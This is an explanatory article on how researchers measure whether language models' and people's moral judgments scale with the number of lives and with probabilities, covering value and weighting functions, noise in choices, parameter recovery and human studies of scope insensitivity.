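# How language models weigh numbers of lives and risk in moral choices

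## What it means for a judgment to track the number of lives

Scope sensitivity is how much a judgment changes with the number of people affected. Psychologists have long measured it in people, whose concern tends to grow far more slowly than the number of victims. Researchers now apply the same methods to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people have begun to ask chatbots who should get help and how much risk is worth taking.

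Suppose a rescue boat can reach either five people or one, but not both, and on another day either 105 people or 101. A judge who saves the larger group each time could be weighing the numbers in different ways. A judge who counts the difference sees four extra lives on both days and should care equally about both choices. A judge who attends to the ratio sees a group five times as large on the first day and only 4% larger on the second, and will be close to indifferent about the second choice. A judge who checks only which number is bigger will find 105 against 101 as clear a case as a million against one.

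These judges all save the larger group, so telling them apart requires a reason not to. Suppose the larger rescue would cause a crew member to lose a hand. A judge who thinks saving four more lives justifies that injury will accept it both for five against one and for 105 against 101, while a judge who looks at ratios may accept it in the first case and refuse in the second. Changing the difference between the groups identifies the judge who only looks for the bigger number. With two people against one, the larger rescue saves only one more life, but that judge still accepts the injury.

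### Curves for lives and for chances

A value function describes how the value a judge attaches to an outcome changes with its size, here the number of lives saved. The simplest one is a straight line. If every life counts equally, saving a hundred people is worth a hundred times as much as saving one, and going from 101 to 105 is worth as much as going from 1 to 5. Paul Slovic's 2007 essay *If I look at the mass I will never act* (Slovic, 2023) also presents another defensible curve, which bends upwards because a very large loss of life can threaten the survival of a whole community. So the belief that lives matter equally does not by itself settle which curve is right.

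Diminishing sensitivity means that each additional life adds less value than the one before, so the curve flattens. Suppose a judge gives one point for saving one person and another point for every tenfold increase, so that ten people are worth two points and a hundred are worth three. Going from 1 person to 5 adds 0.70 points, while going from 101 to 105 adds less than 0.02. This is the ratio judge from the rescue boat example. Slovic connects the shape of the curve with Weber's law, which holds that a person notices a change in a weight or a light only if it is at least a fixed percentage of the original amount. He expects that saving 88 lives rather than 87 would make almost no difference to people who consider the two rescues separately. When the curve is so flat that the number of lives barely affects the judgment, researchers call this scope insensitivity.

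Psychophysical numbing is a related idea about the total number of people at risk. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) use the term for valuing a life-saving act less when more people are at risk, as when saving 50 people out of 100 seems better than saving 50 out of 10,000.

Most real decisions also involve chance. Suppose one plan saves 100 people for certain, and another has a 50% chance of saving 200 and otherwise saves nobody. Both save 100 people on average, which is their expected number of lives saved. A judge who chooses the certain plan shows risk aversion, which can arise in two ways. The judge's value curve may flatten as the number of lives grows. On the points scale above, saving 200 people is worth 3.3 points, so a 50% chance of saving them is worth 1.65, less than the 3 points for saving 100 for certain. Or the value curve may be straight, but the judge gives the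 50% chance less weight than 50%. A probability weighting function describes this by giving the weight that each stated probability receives in a choice. If 50% is weighted as 40%, the gamble is worth the same as saving 80 people for certain, so the judge still prefers the certain plan.

Probability weighting can also push a judge towards the gamble. A 1% chance of saving 10,000 people saves 100 on average, but somebody who treats 1% as if it were 5% will value it like 500 certain rescues. Researchers therefore can't learn much from a single choice of the safe plan about why the judge made it, and they have to vary the numbers and the probabilities separately. Prospect theory, the account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, includes both curves.

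### Where the shape of the curve matters

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) lists medical triage, grant evaluation and advice on charitable giving among the jobs where language models are now used. In these jobs, scores that rise more and more slowly as the number of lives grows can lead to bad decisions even if no single score looks wrong. Suppose an aid office asks a model to score proposals one at a time, then funds the package with the highest total. Ten clinics that would each save 10 people get two points each on the scale above, for a total of 20. A vaccination drive that would save 1,000 people gets four. If the two packages cost the same, the office funds the clinics and saves 900 fewer people.

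Decisions about safety spending also involve weighing probabilities. A railway might have to choose between a barrier that will certainly prevent one death and signalling that has a 2% chance of averting a crash that would kill 100 people. The signalling saves two people on average, but an adviser that is strongly risk averse, or that treats a 2% chance as zero, will recommend the barrier to every railway that asks. In triage, a model could err by considering only the number of patients. It would send the only ambulance to two patients who each have a 10% chance of survival before one patient who has a 90% chance.

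None of this makes the straight line correct by default. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) points out that an adviser that maximises expected money will make bets its users find unacceptable, while one that copies the users' own curved preferences gives up expected value. The paper treats the choice between these as a normative question without a neutral answer. The case for the straight line is stronger for lives than for money, because a second million pounds benefits its owner less than the first did, whereas being rescued matters as much to the hundredth person as to the first.

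### Why asking a model is unlike surveying people

A language model is a network of numerical weights that a developer adjusts by running large amounts of text through it. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the pre-training stage uses billions or trillions of examples and produces a base model. This stage teaches the model only to assign a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. Software draws one of them, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete.

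The reply to a question about lives is thus a draw from a distribution. If a model gives "A" a probability of 80% and "B" 20%, a hundred requests will return "A" about eighty times. The temperature setting changes these probabilities. The software raises each one to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The 80% becomes 94% at a temperature of 0.5 and 67% at a temperature of 2. Near 0, the model almost always gives the most likely answer. Cohere's documentation page *Temperature* says that output is identical at 0, but Raiyan calls that setting near-deterministic and repeats each question three times there and ten times at 0.7.

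This matters because many studies infer the strength of a preference from how often a model chooses one option. The same model's preference between 105 and 101 will look stronger at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, though its weights are the same. Researchers can't always control the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic removed the sampling parameters from Claude Sonnet 5. Marks and Vollberg requested 0.5 for every model they tested, but OpenAI's reasoning models accept only 1.0, and the service they used to access the models did not report which temperature it had applied.

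A hundred answers from one model are also a different kind of sample from the answers of a hundred people, who differ in upbringing, beliefs and patience. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) describes the variation between repeated runs as noise around one fixed judgment. A higher temperature can only spread out the distribution that the model already has. Marks and Vollberg simulate 30 "LLM-participants" for each model, each an independent series of requests with its own random seed, which fixes which questions appear and in what order. A narrow margin of error over such runs means that the researchers know that model's distribution well, but it is not evidence about other models. Raiyan therefore treats repeated runs of a model as replicates and gives every model equal weight in the pooled results.

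Somebody who has just answered the question about five people and one still remembers it on reaching the question about 105 and 101, and may adjust the second answer to fit the first. A model works only from the text in the current request, so each new chat starts afresh unless the researcher pastes in the earlier exchange. (Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describes an option that keeps a conversation on the company's servers between requests, but a thread expires five minutes after the last request.) Marks and Vollberg put the same questions to a model in three arrangements: each in its own prompt, each below a record of the model's previous answers, and all together in one numbered list. Psychologists call judging an option alone separate evaluation, and judging it side by side with another joint evaluation. Experimenters need different groups of people to keep the two apart, but they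 can do it with a single model by starting a new chat.

Training after the first stage also affects how a model answers. A base model continues text, so after a question about two boats it may write three more questions, as an exam paper would. Anthropic's glossary says that models at this stage are not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, which trains the model to follow requests and behave as an assistant. This usually includes rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Instruction tuning also gives a model much of its manner, such as its sympathetic tone, its balanced paragraph on both sides, and its refusal to choose between human lives.

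Leaving out refusals can badly distort a result. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 requests, saves the five people 38 times and saves the one person twice. A researcher who drops the refusals reports that the model saves the larger group 95% of the time, although it made a choice in only 40 of the 100 cases. Raiyan excludes replies from which software cannot extract an answer, but reports the rate of exclusion for each model and experiment. Raiyan also compares base models with their tuned versions, but warns that the two may differ in training data as well, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of tuning. Base models also need different questions. Marks and Vollberg wrote theirs to break off mid-sentence, so that the natural continuation would be a rating.

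Finally, a model may write out its reasoning before it answers, either because the prompt asks for it or because the developer built the model to do so. This reasoning is called a chain of thought. It lets a model work out that half of 200 is 100 before choosing, a step it has no room to write if it must reply with one letter. Researchers can also vary the kind of reasoning. Raiyan compares no reasoning with general step-by-step thinking, with reflection on what the victims are going through, and with a calculation of lives saved per dollar.

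Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, advises researchers to vary the wording, order, format and language of a task, since even punctuation may affect a model's output. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, argue that researchers who use models as stand-ins for human participants must check them against human answers for every new application. A study of how a model itself values lives doesn't require the model to match people. But a model whose curve looks human on one set of questions may still differ from people on the next.

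### Ways of asking

A forced choice makes the model pick one of two options, usually by a letter. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes two states of the world, asks which the model would prefer and adds the instruction "Please respond with only 'A' or 'B'". It repeats each question, swaps the order of the options and turns the counts into a probability of choosing each outcome. Swapping the order keeps a bias toward "A" from looking like a preference for one outcome, but a model that always answers "A" will score 50%, the same as one that weighed both outcomes and found them equal. The format makes it practical to run thousands of comparisons, but the model can't call two outcomes equal or decline to answer, and the results are stated preferences about hypothetical rescues.

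With a rating, the model scores an outcome on a fixed scale. Raiyan has models rate ten feelings, such as distress and compassion, from 1 to 7, while Marks and Vollberg use a scale from –50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Ratings work even when there is no other outcome to compare. But because the scale has a maximum, a model that gives a 7 to the rescue of five people cannot give a higher rating to the rescue of 105.

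In an allocation test, the model decides how much money to give instead of assigning a score. Raiyan casts the model as an evaluator for a charity and offers a hypothetical budget of $5, to give in whole dollars, for causes with anywhere from one victim to three million. That budget is too small for donations to grow in proportion to the number of victims, since a judge who gives $1 for one person would need $3 million for the largest group. If donations don't rise with the number of victims, the budget may be as much the reason as the model's judgment.

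To bring in probability, researchers have the model choose many times between a sure outcome and a risky one, varying the amounts. The pattern of choices shows how good the sure outcome must be before the model prefers it. Marks and Vollberg use sums of between £0.20 and £12, drawn in advance so that they don't depend on the model's answers. They set most of the sure amounts close to the gamble's average payoff, where a choice is most informative, and alternate which option comes first. Questions about lives can take the same form, with people saved in place of pounds. Mazeika and colleagues also use lotteries to check whether a model's choices are consistent. If they are, the value the model places on a lottery should equal the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

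## How a value curve is recovered from choices

Researchers estimate a model's value curve by fitting a formula to its recorded choices, because an answer such as "B" doesn't give a figure for how much the model values 105 lives. They choose a formula with one or two adjustable numbers (its parameters), calculate how often a judge who followed the formula would choose each option, and search for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. The resulting curve depends on the answers, the formula, and the formula's assumptions about why the same judge sometimes gives different answers to the same question.

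### Value, weight and choice

The usual formula for value is a power function:

v(N) = N^α

In the power function v(N) = N^α, v(N) is the value of saving N lives and the exponent α sets the shape of the curve. At α = 1 the curve is a straight line. At α = 0.5 value grows with the square root of N, so saving 100 people is worth ten times as much as saving one. Any α between 0 and 1 gives diminishing sensitivity, and an α above 1 gives the upward bend that Slovic defends for very large losses of life. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) uses the power function for money, with an extra multiplier for losses because people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

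The main alternative to a power function is a logarithm, v(N) = ln N, which adds the same amount of value each time the number of lives doubles. A power function instead multiplies the value with each doubling, by 1.41 at α = 0.5. A logarithm and a power function with a small α have similar shapes over a narrow range of numbers but diverge over a wide one. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so this formula can't describe a rescue that saves nobody unless the researcher changes it, for instance to ln(1 + N). *Utility Engineering* fits logarithmic curves with separate parameters for each group of people.

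For chances, Tversky and Kahneman proposed this probability weighting function:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The parameter γ sets how much the function distorts probabilities, with no distortion at γ = 1. When γ is below 1, the function raises small probabilities and lowers moderate and large ones. At 0.61, Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate for monetary gains, a 1% chance counts as 5.5%, a 50% chance as 42% and a 99% chance as 91%. A gamble that saves N people with probability p, and otherwise nobody, has the value w(p) × v(N). If the worse outcome saves M people, the value is v(M) + w(p) × [v(N) − v(M)].

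The last formula turns differences in value into probabilities of choosing:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × [v(A) − v(B)]))

Psychologists call this the softmax or logit rule, and β measures how sensitive the judge is to a difference in value. Wilson and Collins (2019) explain in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* that a judge with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with an infinite β always takes the more valuable option. In between, the chance of choosing the better option depends only on the product of β and the value difference. A product of 1 gives a 73% chance, 2.2 gives 90% and 4.6 gives 99%. Lowering a language model's temperature raises β. If a model replies with a single letter, running it at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1 doubles the β that a researcher will estimate.

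The formulas for value, weight and choice make predictions only when combined. Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, built 256 combinations from twenty published functions and fitted them all to experimental data. The functions interacted significantly, so how well a value function fits the data can depend on the weighting function and choice rule used with it.

### Why choices between sure numbers give only a ranking

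A judge with no noise always saves the larger group when both rescues are certain to succeed, whether its value curve is a straight line, a square root, a logarithm or a curve that bends upwards. Asking more such questions would not narrow down the shape, because every increasing curve predicts the same answers. The answers establish only the order in which the judge ranks the outcomes.

Economists have long argued about whether utility, their word for value in this sense, can mean more than a ranking. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) call the view that it can't "ordinalism". They credit the philosopher Patrick Suppes with the main departure from it, in which utility represents differences in strength of preference and is still empirically linked to choices. Anyone who reports that a language model's value curve for lives flattens is taking Suppes's side, and has to explain how the choices reveal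 those differences.

Three kinds of evidence can reveal the shape of the value curve. If a judge's answers vary, they will be less consistent when two options are close in value, so how often the judge picks each option indicates the size of the gap. A judge choosing between saving 30 people for certain and a gamble that saves either 100 or nobody has to compare the value of going from 0 to 30 people saved with the value of going from 30 to 100. A judge who can trade lives against something else, such as money or an injury, shows how much of it an extra life is worth at different points on the curve.

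### Five against one, ten against six, 104 against 100

The method that relies on noise holds the difference between the groups constant and moves both numbers up. Suppose a model saves five people over one in 90% of its answers. On its own, that fits any curve, because a researcher can always pick a β that yields 90%. Then the researcher asks about 10 against 6 and 104 against 100, where the larger rescue again saves four more lives. If β stays the same throughout, these are the predictions:

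| Curve | 5 or 1 | 10 or 6 | 104 or 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (α = 1) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Square root (α = 0.5) | 90% | 78% | 59% |
| Logarithm | 90% | 67% | 51% |
| Straight line, noise growing with the numbers | 90% | 70% | 52% |

The straight-line judge compares the options by their difference, which is 4 in every question. The logarithmic judge compares them by their ratio, which falls from 5 to 1.67 and then to 1.04, so its choice is almost random by the third question.

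The last row of the table shows the problem with this method. It describes a judge who values every life equally but whose answers get noisier as the groups get larger, with β inversely proportional to the total number of people in the two groups. This is plausible, since it is harder to have a precise sense of a hundred people than of five. The judge's predicted choices are within three percentage points of the logarithm's, and a slightly different rule for the noise would make them identical. A fall from 90% to 51% is therefore good evidence that the model responds less to four extra lives as the groups get larger, but no number of further questions of this kind can show whether its value curve flattens or its noise grows.

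Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) state in *Time will tell* that when choices vary, researchers can't infer preferences without assumptions about how the noise is distributed. They propose also recording how long each choice takes, because response times that meet a simple condition reveal preferences without such assumptions. This is of little use for a language model that replies with one letter, because it does the same amount of computation for easy and hard choices. But a researcher can ask the model whether 104 or 100 is larger, without mentioning lives. If it always answers correctly, misreading the numbers doesn't explain a 51% split over lives, though noise could still enter when the model turns the numbers into a preference.

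Sensitivity, β, also depends on the shape of the value curve, so it can't be compared directly between judges whose curves differ. The judges in the first three rows all save five people over one 90% of the time, but their β values are 0.55, 1.78 and 1.37. The straight-line judge's β of 0.55 is an amount per life, while the square-root judge's 1.78 is an amount per square root of a life. *Psychological parameters have units*, a paper on fitting models such as prospect theory, calls comparing sensitivities across people with different risk aversion "meaningless and forbidden". Ranking language models by β to show how decisive they are about lives has the same problem if their curves differ.

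Fixing β in advance does not solve the problem. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) fits language models' choices between lotteries with a choice rule that has no β, which amounts to setting β to 1. The fitted value function then reflects noise as well as curvature. For example, the straight-line judge saves five over one 90% of the time. With β fixed at 1, that answer alone would give an α of 0.72, which means a flattening curve, even though the judge counts every life equally.

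Trading lives against another good avoids much of this. In the earlier example, a crew member will lose a hand if the boat makes the larger rescue. If the judge finds this only just acceptable for saving five people over one, the researcher sets the smaller group at 100 and raises the larger group until the injury is again only just acceptable. A straight-line judge reaches this balance point at 104, a square-root judge at 126 and a logarithmic judge at 500. These differences are large, and random errors that fall equally on both sides don't move the balance point. The method assumes that the injury counts for the same amount in both questions and that the judge is willing to weigh it at all. A judge who refuses on principle to maim anyone will never reach a balance point, however large the group becomes.

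### Thirty lives for certain or a chance of a hundred

Gambles offer another way to the curve, and bring in the weighting function as a complication. Suppose a model is indifferent between saving 30 people for certain and a 50% chance of saving 100. The two options must then have equal value:

30^α = w(0.5) × 100^α

Dividing both sides by 100^α leaves 0.3^α = w(0.5), one equation with two unknowns. If the model weights a 50% chance as 50%, α is ln 0.5 / ln 0.3, or about 0.58, and the curve flattens a good deal. If the curve is a straight line, α is 1 and w(0.5) is 0.3, so the model weights a 50% chance as 30%. Pairs of values between these two also fit. With the 42% weight from Tversky and Kahneman's median, for example, α is 0.72.

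More questions help only if they vary the right things. Multiplying both numbers by ten, to 300 for certain or a 50% chance of 1,000, gives the same equation again, because the equation depends only on their ratio. It does test the power function, which predicts that the ratio at which the two options are equally good stays the same at any scale. A judge whose value is ln(1 + N) would fail this test, finding a 50% chance of saving 100 people as good as saving 9 for certain, but a 50% chance of saving 10,000 only as good as saving 99. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the power function fit fairly well. Participants' median cash equivalent, the sure amount they found as good as the gamble, was $36 for a 50% chance of $100 and $76 for a 50% chance of $200.

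Changing the probability separates the explanations much better. With a 10% chance of saving 100 people, the judge with α = 0.58 and undistorted probabilities is indifferent at about 2 certain rescues. The straight-line judge, whose γ of 0.43 makes w(0.5) equal to 0.3, is indifferent at about 19. With a 90% chance, the figures are 83 and 50. A researcher who assumes Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function could tell these two judges apart with a few questions.

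But the result depends on that weighting function. If any weighting function were allowed, a straight value line with w(p) = p^1.74 would match the flattening judge on every gamble that saves either N people or nobody, at every probability and every N. Keeping the probability fixed and changing the worse outcome separates the two judges. For example, a gamble could save 200 people with a 50% chance and 100 otherwise. The weight on 50% is unchanged, but both outcomes now lie on a higher, straighter stretch of the flattening curve. The judge with α = 0.58 is indifferent between this gamble and saving 146 people for certain, close to the average of 150. The straight-line judge with w(0.5) = 0.3 is indifferent at 130.

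In Tversky and Kahneman's data, the median value participants placed on an even chance of $100 or $200 was $141. It should have been $136 if the $36 came entirely from a distorted weighting of the 50% chance, with a straight value line, and $147 if it came entirely from a flattening value curve. Distorted weighting and a flattening curve therefore both seem to have played a part, at least for money. These are medians over 25 graduate students, so they may not describe any one student.

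Tversky and Kahneman inferred sure equivalents from choices instead of asking people to name an amount. Participants saw a gamble on a computer beside seven sure sums and chose between the gamble and each sum. They then did the same with seven more sums, spaced closely around the point where they had switched. The sure equivalent was the midpoint between the lowest sum accepted and the highest rejected. Participants repeated this for 28 gambles with gains and 28 with losses. An experiment on lives could use the same procedure if it varied the probabilities and included some gambles in which the worse outcome also saves people.

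*Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses switching points of this sort to estimate curvature and probability weighting in language models. Each switching point gives two inequalities that rule out some combinations of curvature and weighting, and the estimates are the midpoints of the remaining ranges. For instance, if a model prefers a 50% chance of saving 100 people to saving 25 for certain, but prefers saving 35 for certain to the gamble, and if it doesn't distort probabilities, its α must lie between 0.50 and 0.66. The midpoint is 0.58, but 0.51 fits the choices equally well.

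### Recovering curves that are already known

Parameter recovery is the standard way to check whether an experiment can measure what it is meant to measure. In the procedure Wilson and Collins describe, researchers simulate the answers that judges with known parameters would give to the planned questions, fit the formulas to those answers as if they were real, and compare the fitted parameters with the known ones. Their demonstration used simulated players who learned which of two slot machines paid out more often. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 choices each, and got good estimates of β between 1 and 10 and worse ones outside that range.

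For lives, a recovery exercise would start by simulating answers to the three constant-difference questions from judges with straight-line, square-root and logarithmic value curves. Simple arithmetic shows what to expect. If a logarithmic judge answers each question ten times, it will save ten people over six at least nine times in about 11% of experiments, and so look like a straight-line judge. This happens in only about 1% of experiments for 104 against 100, which makes that question the best of the three for ruling out a straight line. It is less useful for telling a square root from a logarithm, because the predictions are 59% and 51% and the standard error with 100 answers is 5 points. The question about 10 against 6 separates those two curves better, at 78% and 67%, so a researcher who ran the simulation first would add more questions like it.

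Wilson and Collins also recommend checking whether the recovered parameters are correlated when the original ones were not. If every gamble used a 50% chance, the fitted values of α and γ would fall along the curve 0.3^α = w(0.5), and flatter value curves would always come with milder distortion of probabilities. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* describes an earlier recovery study of prospect theory by Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers, in which the multiplier for losses was hard to recover because it was correlated with the curvature for losses.

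Wilson and Collins warn that a successful recovery is a best case, because the simulated judges follow the same formula that the researcher fits. The choice rule above adds noise after the judge has valued the options. In *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, Bhatia and Loomes (2017) also let α vary from one question to the next, and offered a simulated judge $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. With α averaging 0.9, the judge typically preferred the sure $5, yet took the gamble 53% of the time. This happens because, under the power function, the gamble is ahead by 3.0 units of value when α rises to 1.4, but the sure amount is ahead by only 0.65 when α falls to 0.4, so the increases in α have more effect on the choices.

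Fitting such choices with a formula that ignored this variation in preferences overestimated α for judges whose true α was low and underestimated it for judges whose true α was high. Strongly risk-averse judges looked less risk averse than they were, risk-neutral judges looked risk averse, and judges who took probabilities at face value seemed to overweight small ones. Language models that write out a chain of thought could plausibly vary in the same way, because a model may calculate the expected number of lives in one run and focus on the people who are certain to be saved in the next. Estimates from such models should at least be checked against simulated judges whose preferences vary like this.

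Many models create the opposite problem because their answers hardly vary. Suppose a model saves the larger group in 100 out of 100 answers to all three constant-difference questions. A straight line with a β of 1.2 and a logarithm with a β of 117 both predict at least 99% each time. The fit keeps improving slightly as β rises, so the software stops at whatever upper limit the researcher set. Wilson and Collins say that an estimate at its boundary is often a warning sign. Wang and colleagues obtained loss multipliers of 0.01 for two of their seven models and read them as signs of irregular choices. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) report an extreme case in *LLM economicus*, from a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Llama 2 13B, an older open model, rejected every offer, and its estimated envy parameter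 was too large to show on the graph.

Raising the temperature will not make the curve recoverable if the model's probabilities are so lopsided that it still gives the same answer every time. Some services report the probabilities of "A" and "B", which lets a researcher distinguish 99.9% from 99.99%, although the objection about growing noise applies to these figures too. Near-deterministic replies are much less of a problem for methods that look for a balance point. A model that always takes 35 certain rescues and always turns down 25 has a switching point between those numbers, so the researcher can ask about 28 and 32 next.

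A rating scale's upper limit also distorts the fitted curve. Once a model has given the highest score, it can't rate anything higher, so the curve goes flat.

Refusals can change the shape of the recovered curve even when the model's preferences stay the same. Suppose a model answers all 100 requests about five people and one, and saves the five 90 times. Asked 100 times about 104 people and 100, it refuses 60 times and saves the larger group in 36 of the other 40 trials. A researcher who drops the refusals finds 90% for both questions and reports a straight line. A researcher who treats each refusal as indifference, and splits the 60 evenly between the options, finds 66% on the second question and fits an α of about 0.67. Which estimate is closer to the truth depends on why the model refused. If it is generally reluctant to choose between people, dropping the refusals is reasonable. If it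 refuses because 104 and 100 seem about equally good, dropping the refusals discards the experiment's best evidence that the curve flattens.

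## How people value growing numbers of lives

Researchers usually compare a language model's value curve with human curves, which economists and psychologists have estimated from surveys, donations and ratings. Most results show that people respond weakly to large numbers, but how weakly depends on the method, and researchers disagree about the cause.

### Paying to save 2,000 birds or 200,000

The best-known test came out of the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska. Exxon expected government trustees to price the damage by contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something no market sells, and it hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to examine the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked visitors to two shopping malls how much they would pay to cover oil-waste ponds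 in which migrating waterfowl were dying. They told some people that the covers would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The three groups offered an average of $80, $78 and $88, and the median offer was $25 in each.

These figures imply an almost flat curve. If payments followed the power function N^α, a rise from $80 to $88 for a hundred times as many birds would put α at 0.02. Individual offers varied widely, with standard deviations between $132 and $187, but allowing for sampling error, α is still at most about 0.1. If payments had grown even as fast as the square root of the number of birds, people would have offered about $800 for the largest programme.

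Of 1,205 people, 206 didn't give a number and 95 wrote $0 in protest. Desvousges and colleagues removed these responses, along with outliers and implausibly large offers, which left 855. They calculated that their samples would have had to at least double for the differences between the groups to become statistically significant, but larger samples would only have made them more certain of a difference of a few dollars.

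The payments don't directly measure how much people value birds. Household budgets are limited, and somebody who would give $80 for 2,000 birds can't be expected to give $8,000 for 200,000. Even the largest number was only about 2% of the waterfowl on the migration route, so people who think in shares of a population had little reason to offer more for the larger numbers. Each person also saw only one number, and the psychologist Christopher Hsee has shown that numbers are hard to judge without a comparison.

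Exxon stood to gain from a result that discredited contingent valuation. According to *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, much of the criticism of the method from those years appeared in a conference volume that Exxon sponsored. Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird study, writes in the foreword to its second edition that Exxon did not pressure the researchers.

Later surveys gave less extreme results. The economist Richard Carson reviewed such tests in 1997 and found that most detected higher payments for larger benefits. Desvousges, Mathews and Train replied in *Adequate Responsiveness to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (2012) that a rise can be statistically significant and still much too small to make sense. Together, these points suggest that payments commonly rise too little as benefits grow, and that the bird study is an unusually extreme case.

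*The Number of Fatalities Drives Disaster Aid* found that real donations after natural disasters depend on how many people died but not on how many survivors were affected, even though only survivors can use the money. An experimenter who varies "the number of victims" without separating deaths from affected survivors could therefore find that the number matters a lot or not at all, depending on which one the scenario mentions.

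### Death tolls in the news and in memory

In the British Academy Review (2010), the psychologist Christopher Olivola asks readers to imagine that the death toll of one disaster rises from 10 to 20 and that of another from 1,000 to 1,010. Ten more people have died in each case, but most readers will find the first change much worse. Weber's law describes this pattern but does not explain it. In 2009, Olivola and Namika Sagara proposed that it arises from the death tolls people have come across before.

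One account of how people react to death tolls applies a theory called decision by sampling. When people hear of a disaster, they recall a sample of other deadly events, from the news or from conversation, and compare the new death toll with each of those. The shock they feel is the proportion of comparisons in which the new toll is at least as large. They therefore don't need a built-in scale for deaths, only a memory and the ability to tell which of two numbers is bigger.

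Suppose a reader remembers twenty events, with 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 14, 18, 30, 45, 80, 150, 400, 2,000 and 30,000 deaths. A toll of 10 is at least as large as ten of them, so its shock value is 50%. A toll of 20 scores 65%. But 1,000 and 1,010 both score 90%, because the reader remembers no event between them. The curve flattens because most of the remembered events are small.

Simple mathematics connects this with the curves from the previous section. Suppose the frequency of events with N deaths is proportional to 1/N^a, up to some largest disaster. The shock value of N is then the share of events with N deaths or fewer. If a is 0, so that large events are as common as small ones, shock rises in a straight line. If a is 0.5, it rises with the square root of N, and if a is 1, with the logarithm. If a is 2, small events are so common that 10 deaths rank at about 90%, 20 deaths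 at 95% and 1,000 deaths at 99.9%. Because a rank can't exceed 100%, the curve has a ceiling, unlike power functions and logarithms.

*Searching Choices* (Moat, Olivola and colleagues, 2016) describes how Olivola and Sagara checked that most death tolls are small. They collected death tolls from natural and industrial disasters between 2003 and 2007. They then searched a Google archive of news headlines from 2000 to 2007 for phrases such as "10 people died" and "11 people died", and counted the articles for each number. They also asked participants to recall deadly events and estimate how many people had died in each. All three sets of numbers roughly followed a power law, with many small tolls and few large ones. The slope was shallower in the news than in the disaster records because journalists give more coverage to large disasters.

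If the theory is right, changing the events that people have in mind should change the curve. Olivola and Sagara tested this in an experiment that manipulated the death tolls participants considered, and the participants' perceptions shifted as predicted. Weber's law and prospect theory do not predict such a shift. Olivola and Sagara also surveyed people in India, Indonesia, Japan and the United States. The curve flattened more in Japan and the United States, which have fewer disasters with very large death tolls.

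The twenty-event memory shows why this could happen. If its ten smallest events were replaced with disasters that killed 600, 900, 1,500, 2,500, 4,000, 6,000, 9,000, 15,000, 40,000 and 100,000 people, a toll of 100 would score 30% instead of 80%, so it would be much less shocking. But going from 1,000 deaths to 10,000 would raise the score from 50% to 80%, instead of from 90% to 95%. The national comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, since these countries also differ in wealth, religion and much else that could affect how people react to deaths.

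This account might also apply to language models. Moat and colleagues argue that how often something appears on the internet approximates how common it is in people's memories, and language models learn from internet text. A model has therefore processed far more reports of three deaths than of three thousand. But training doesn't force a model to rank a new death toll against earlier ones, and a model could instead acquire a flattening curve by imitating how people write about disasters. An experimenter could try to separate these explanations by listing several very large disasters in the prompt before asking the question. If the model ranks tolls by comparison, the list should make it more sensitive to differences between large numbers, as it did for the people in the second example.

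Some results from human studies don't fit decision by sampling well. In one experiment in *The Risks We Dread*, people rated how much they feared risks that would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people. When the victims lived in Germany, fear was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10 (d = 0.53), but about the same for 1,000 deaths as for 100 (d = 0.09). Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers. The paper attributes the plateau to the size of social circles, which contain roughly a hundred people, so a risk that kills 100 could wipe out everybody a person knows.

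When the victims lived in Egypt, or were German tourists there, fear was about the same for 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths. Decision by sampling can't explain both patterns with a single list of remembered disasters. People would have to keep separate lists for nearby and distant places, or recall different events depending on who is in danger. The estimates are imprecise, since the 1.4-point rise had a standard error of 0.7.

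### From diminishing value to collapse

Slovic's essay presents a straight line and an upward-bending curve as ways people could defend valuing lives, and two other curves for how people actually respond. In one, each additional life matters less to people than the one before. In the other, value rises at first and then falls, so a large group in danger can matter less to people than a small group or even one person. Slovic calls this a collapse of compassion. He thinks it happens because feeling motivates people to help, and large numbers fail to produce that feeling.

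*Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* gives some support to the collapse curve. In this experiment, 25 people in a brain scanner read headlines about lives in danger, from one life to tens of thousands, and then learned whether the victims had survived. Their neural responses weakened as the number of lives at risk in their own country grew. For lives abroad, the responses were low for one person, higher for moderate numbers and low again for the largest. Responses to financial risks rose with the amount at stake, so the participants could evidently register large numbers. The sample was small, and a weaker brain response doesn't mean that someone would choose to save fewer people. The participants' willingness to pay, measured separately, was also insensitive to scope.

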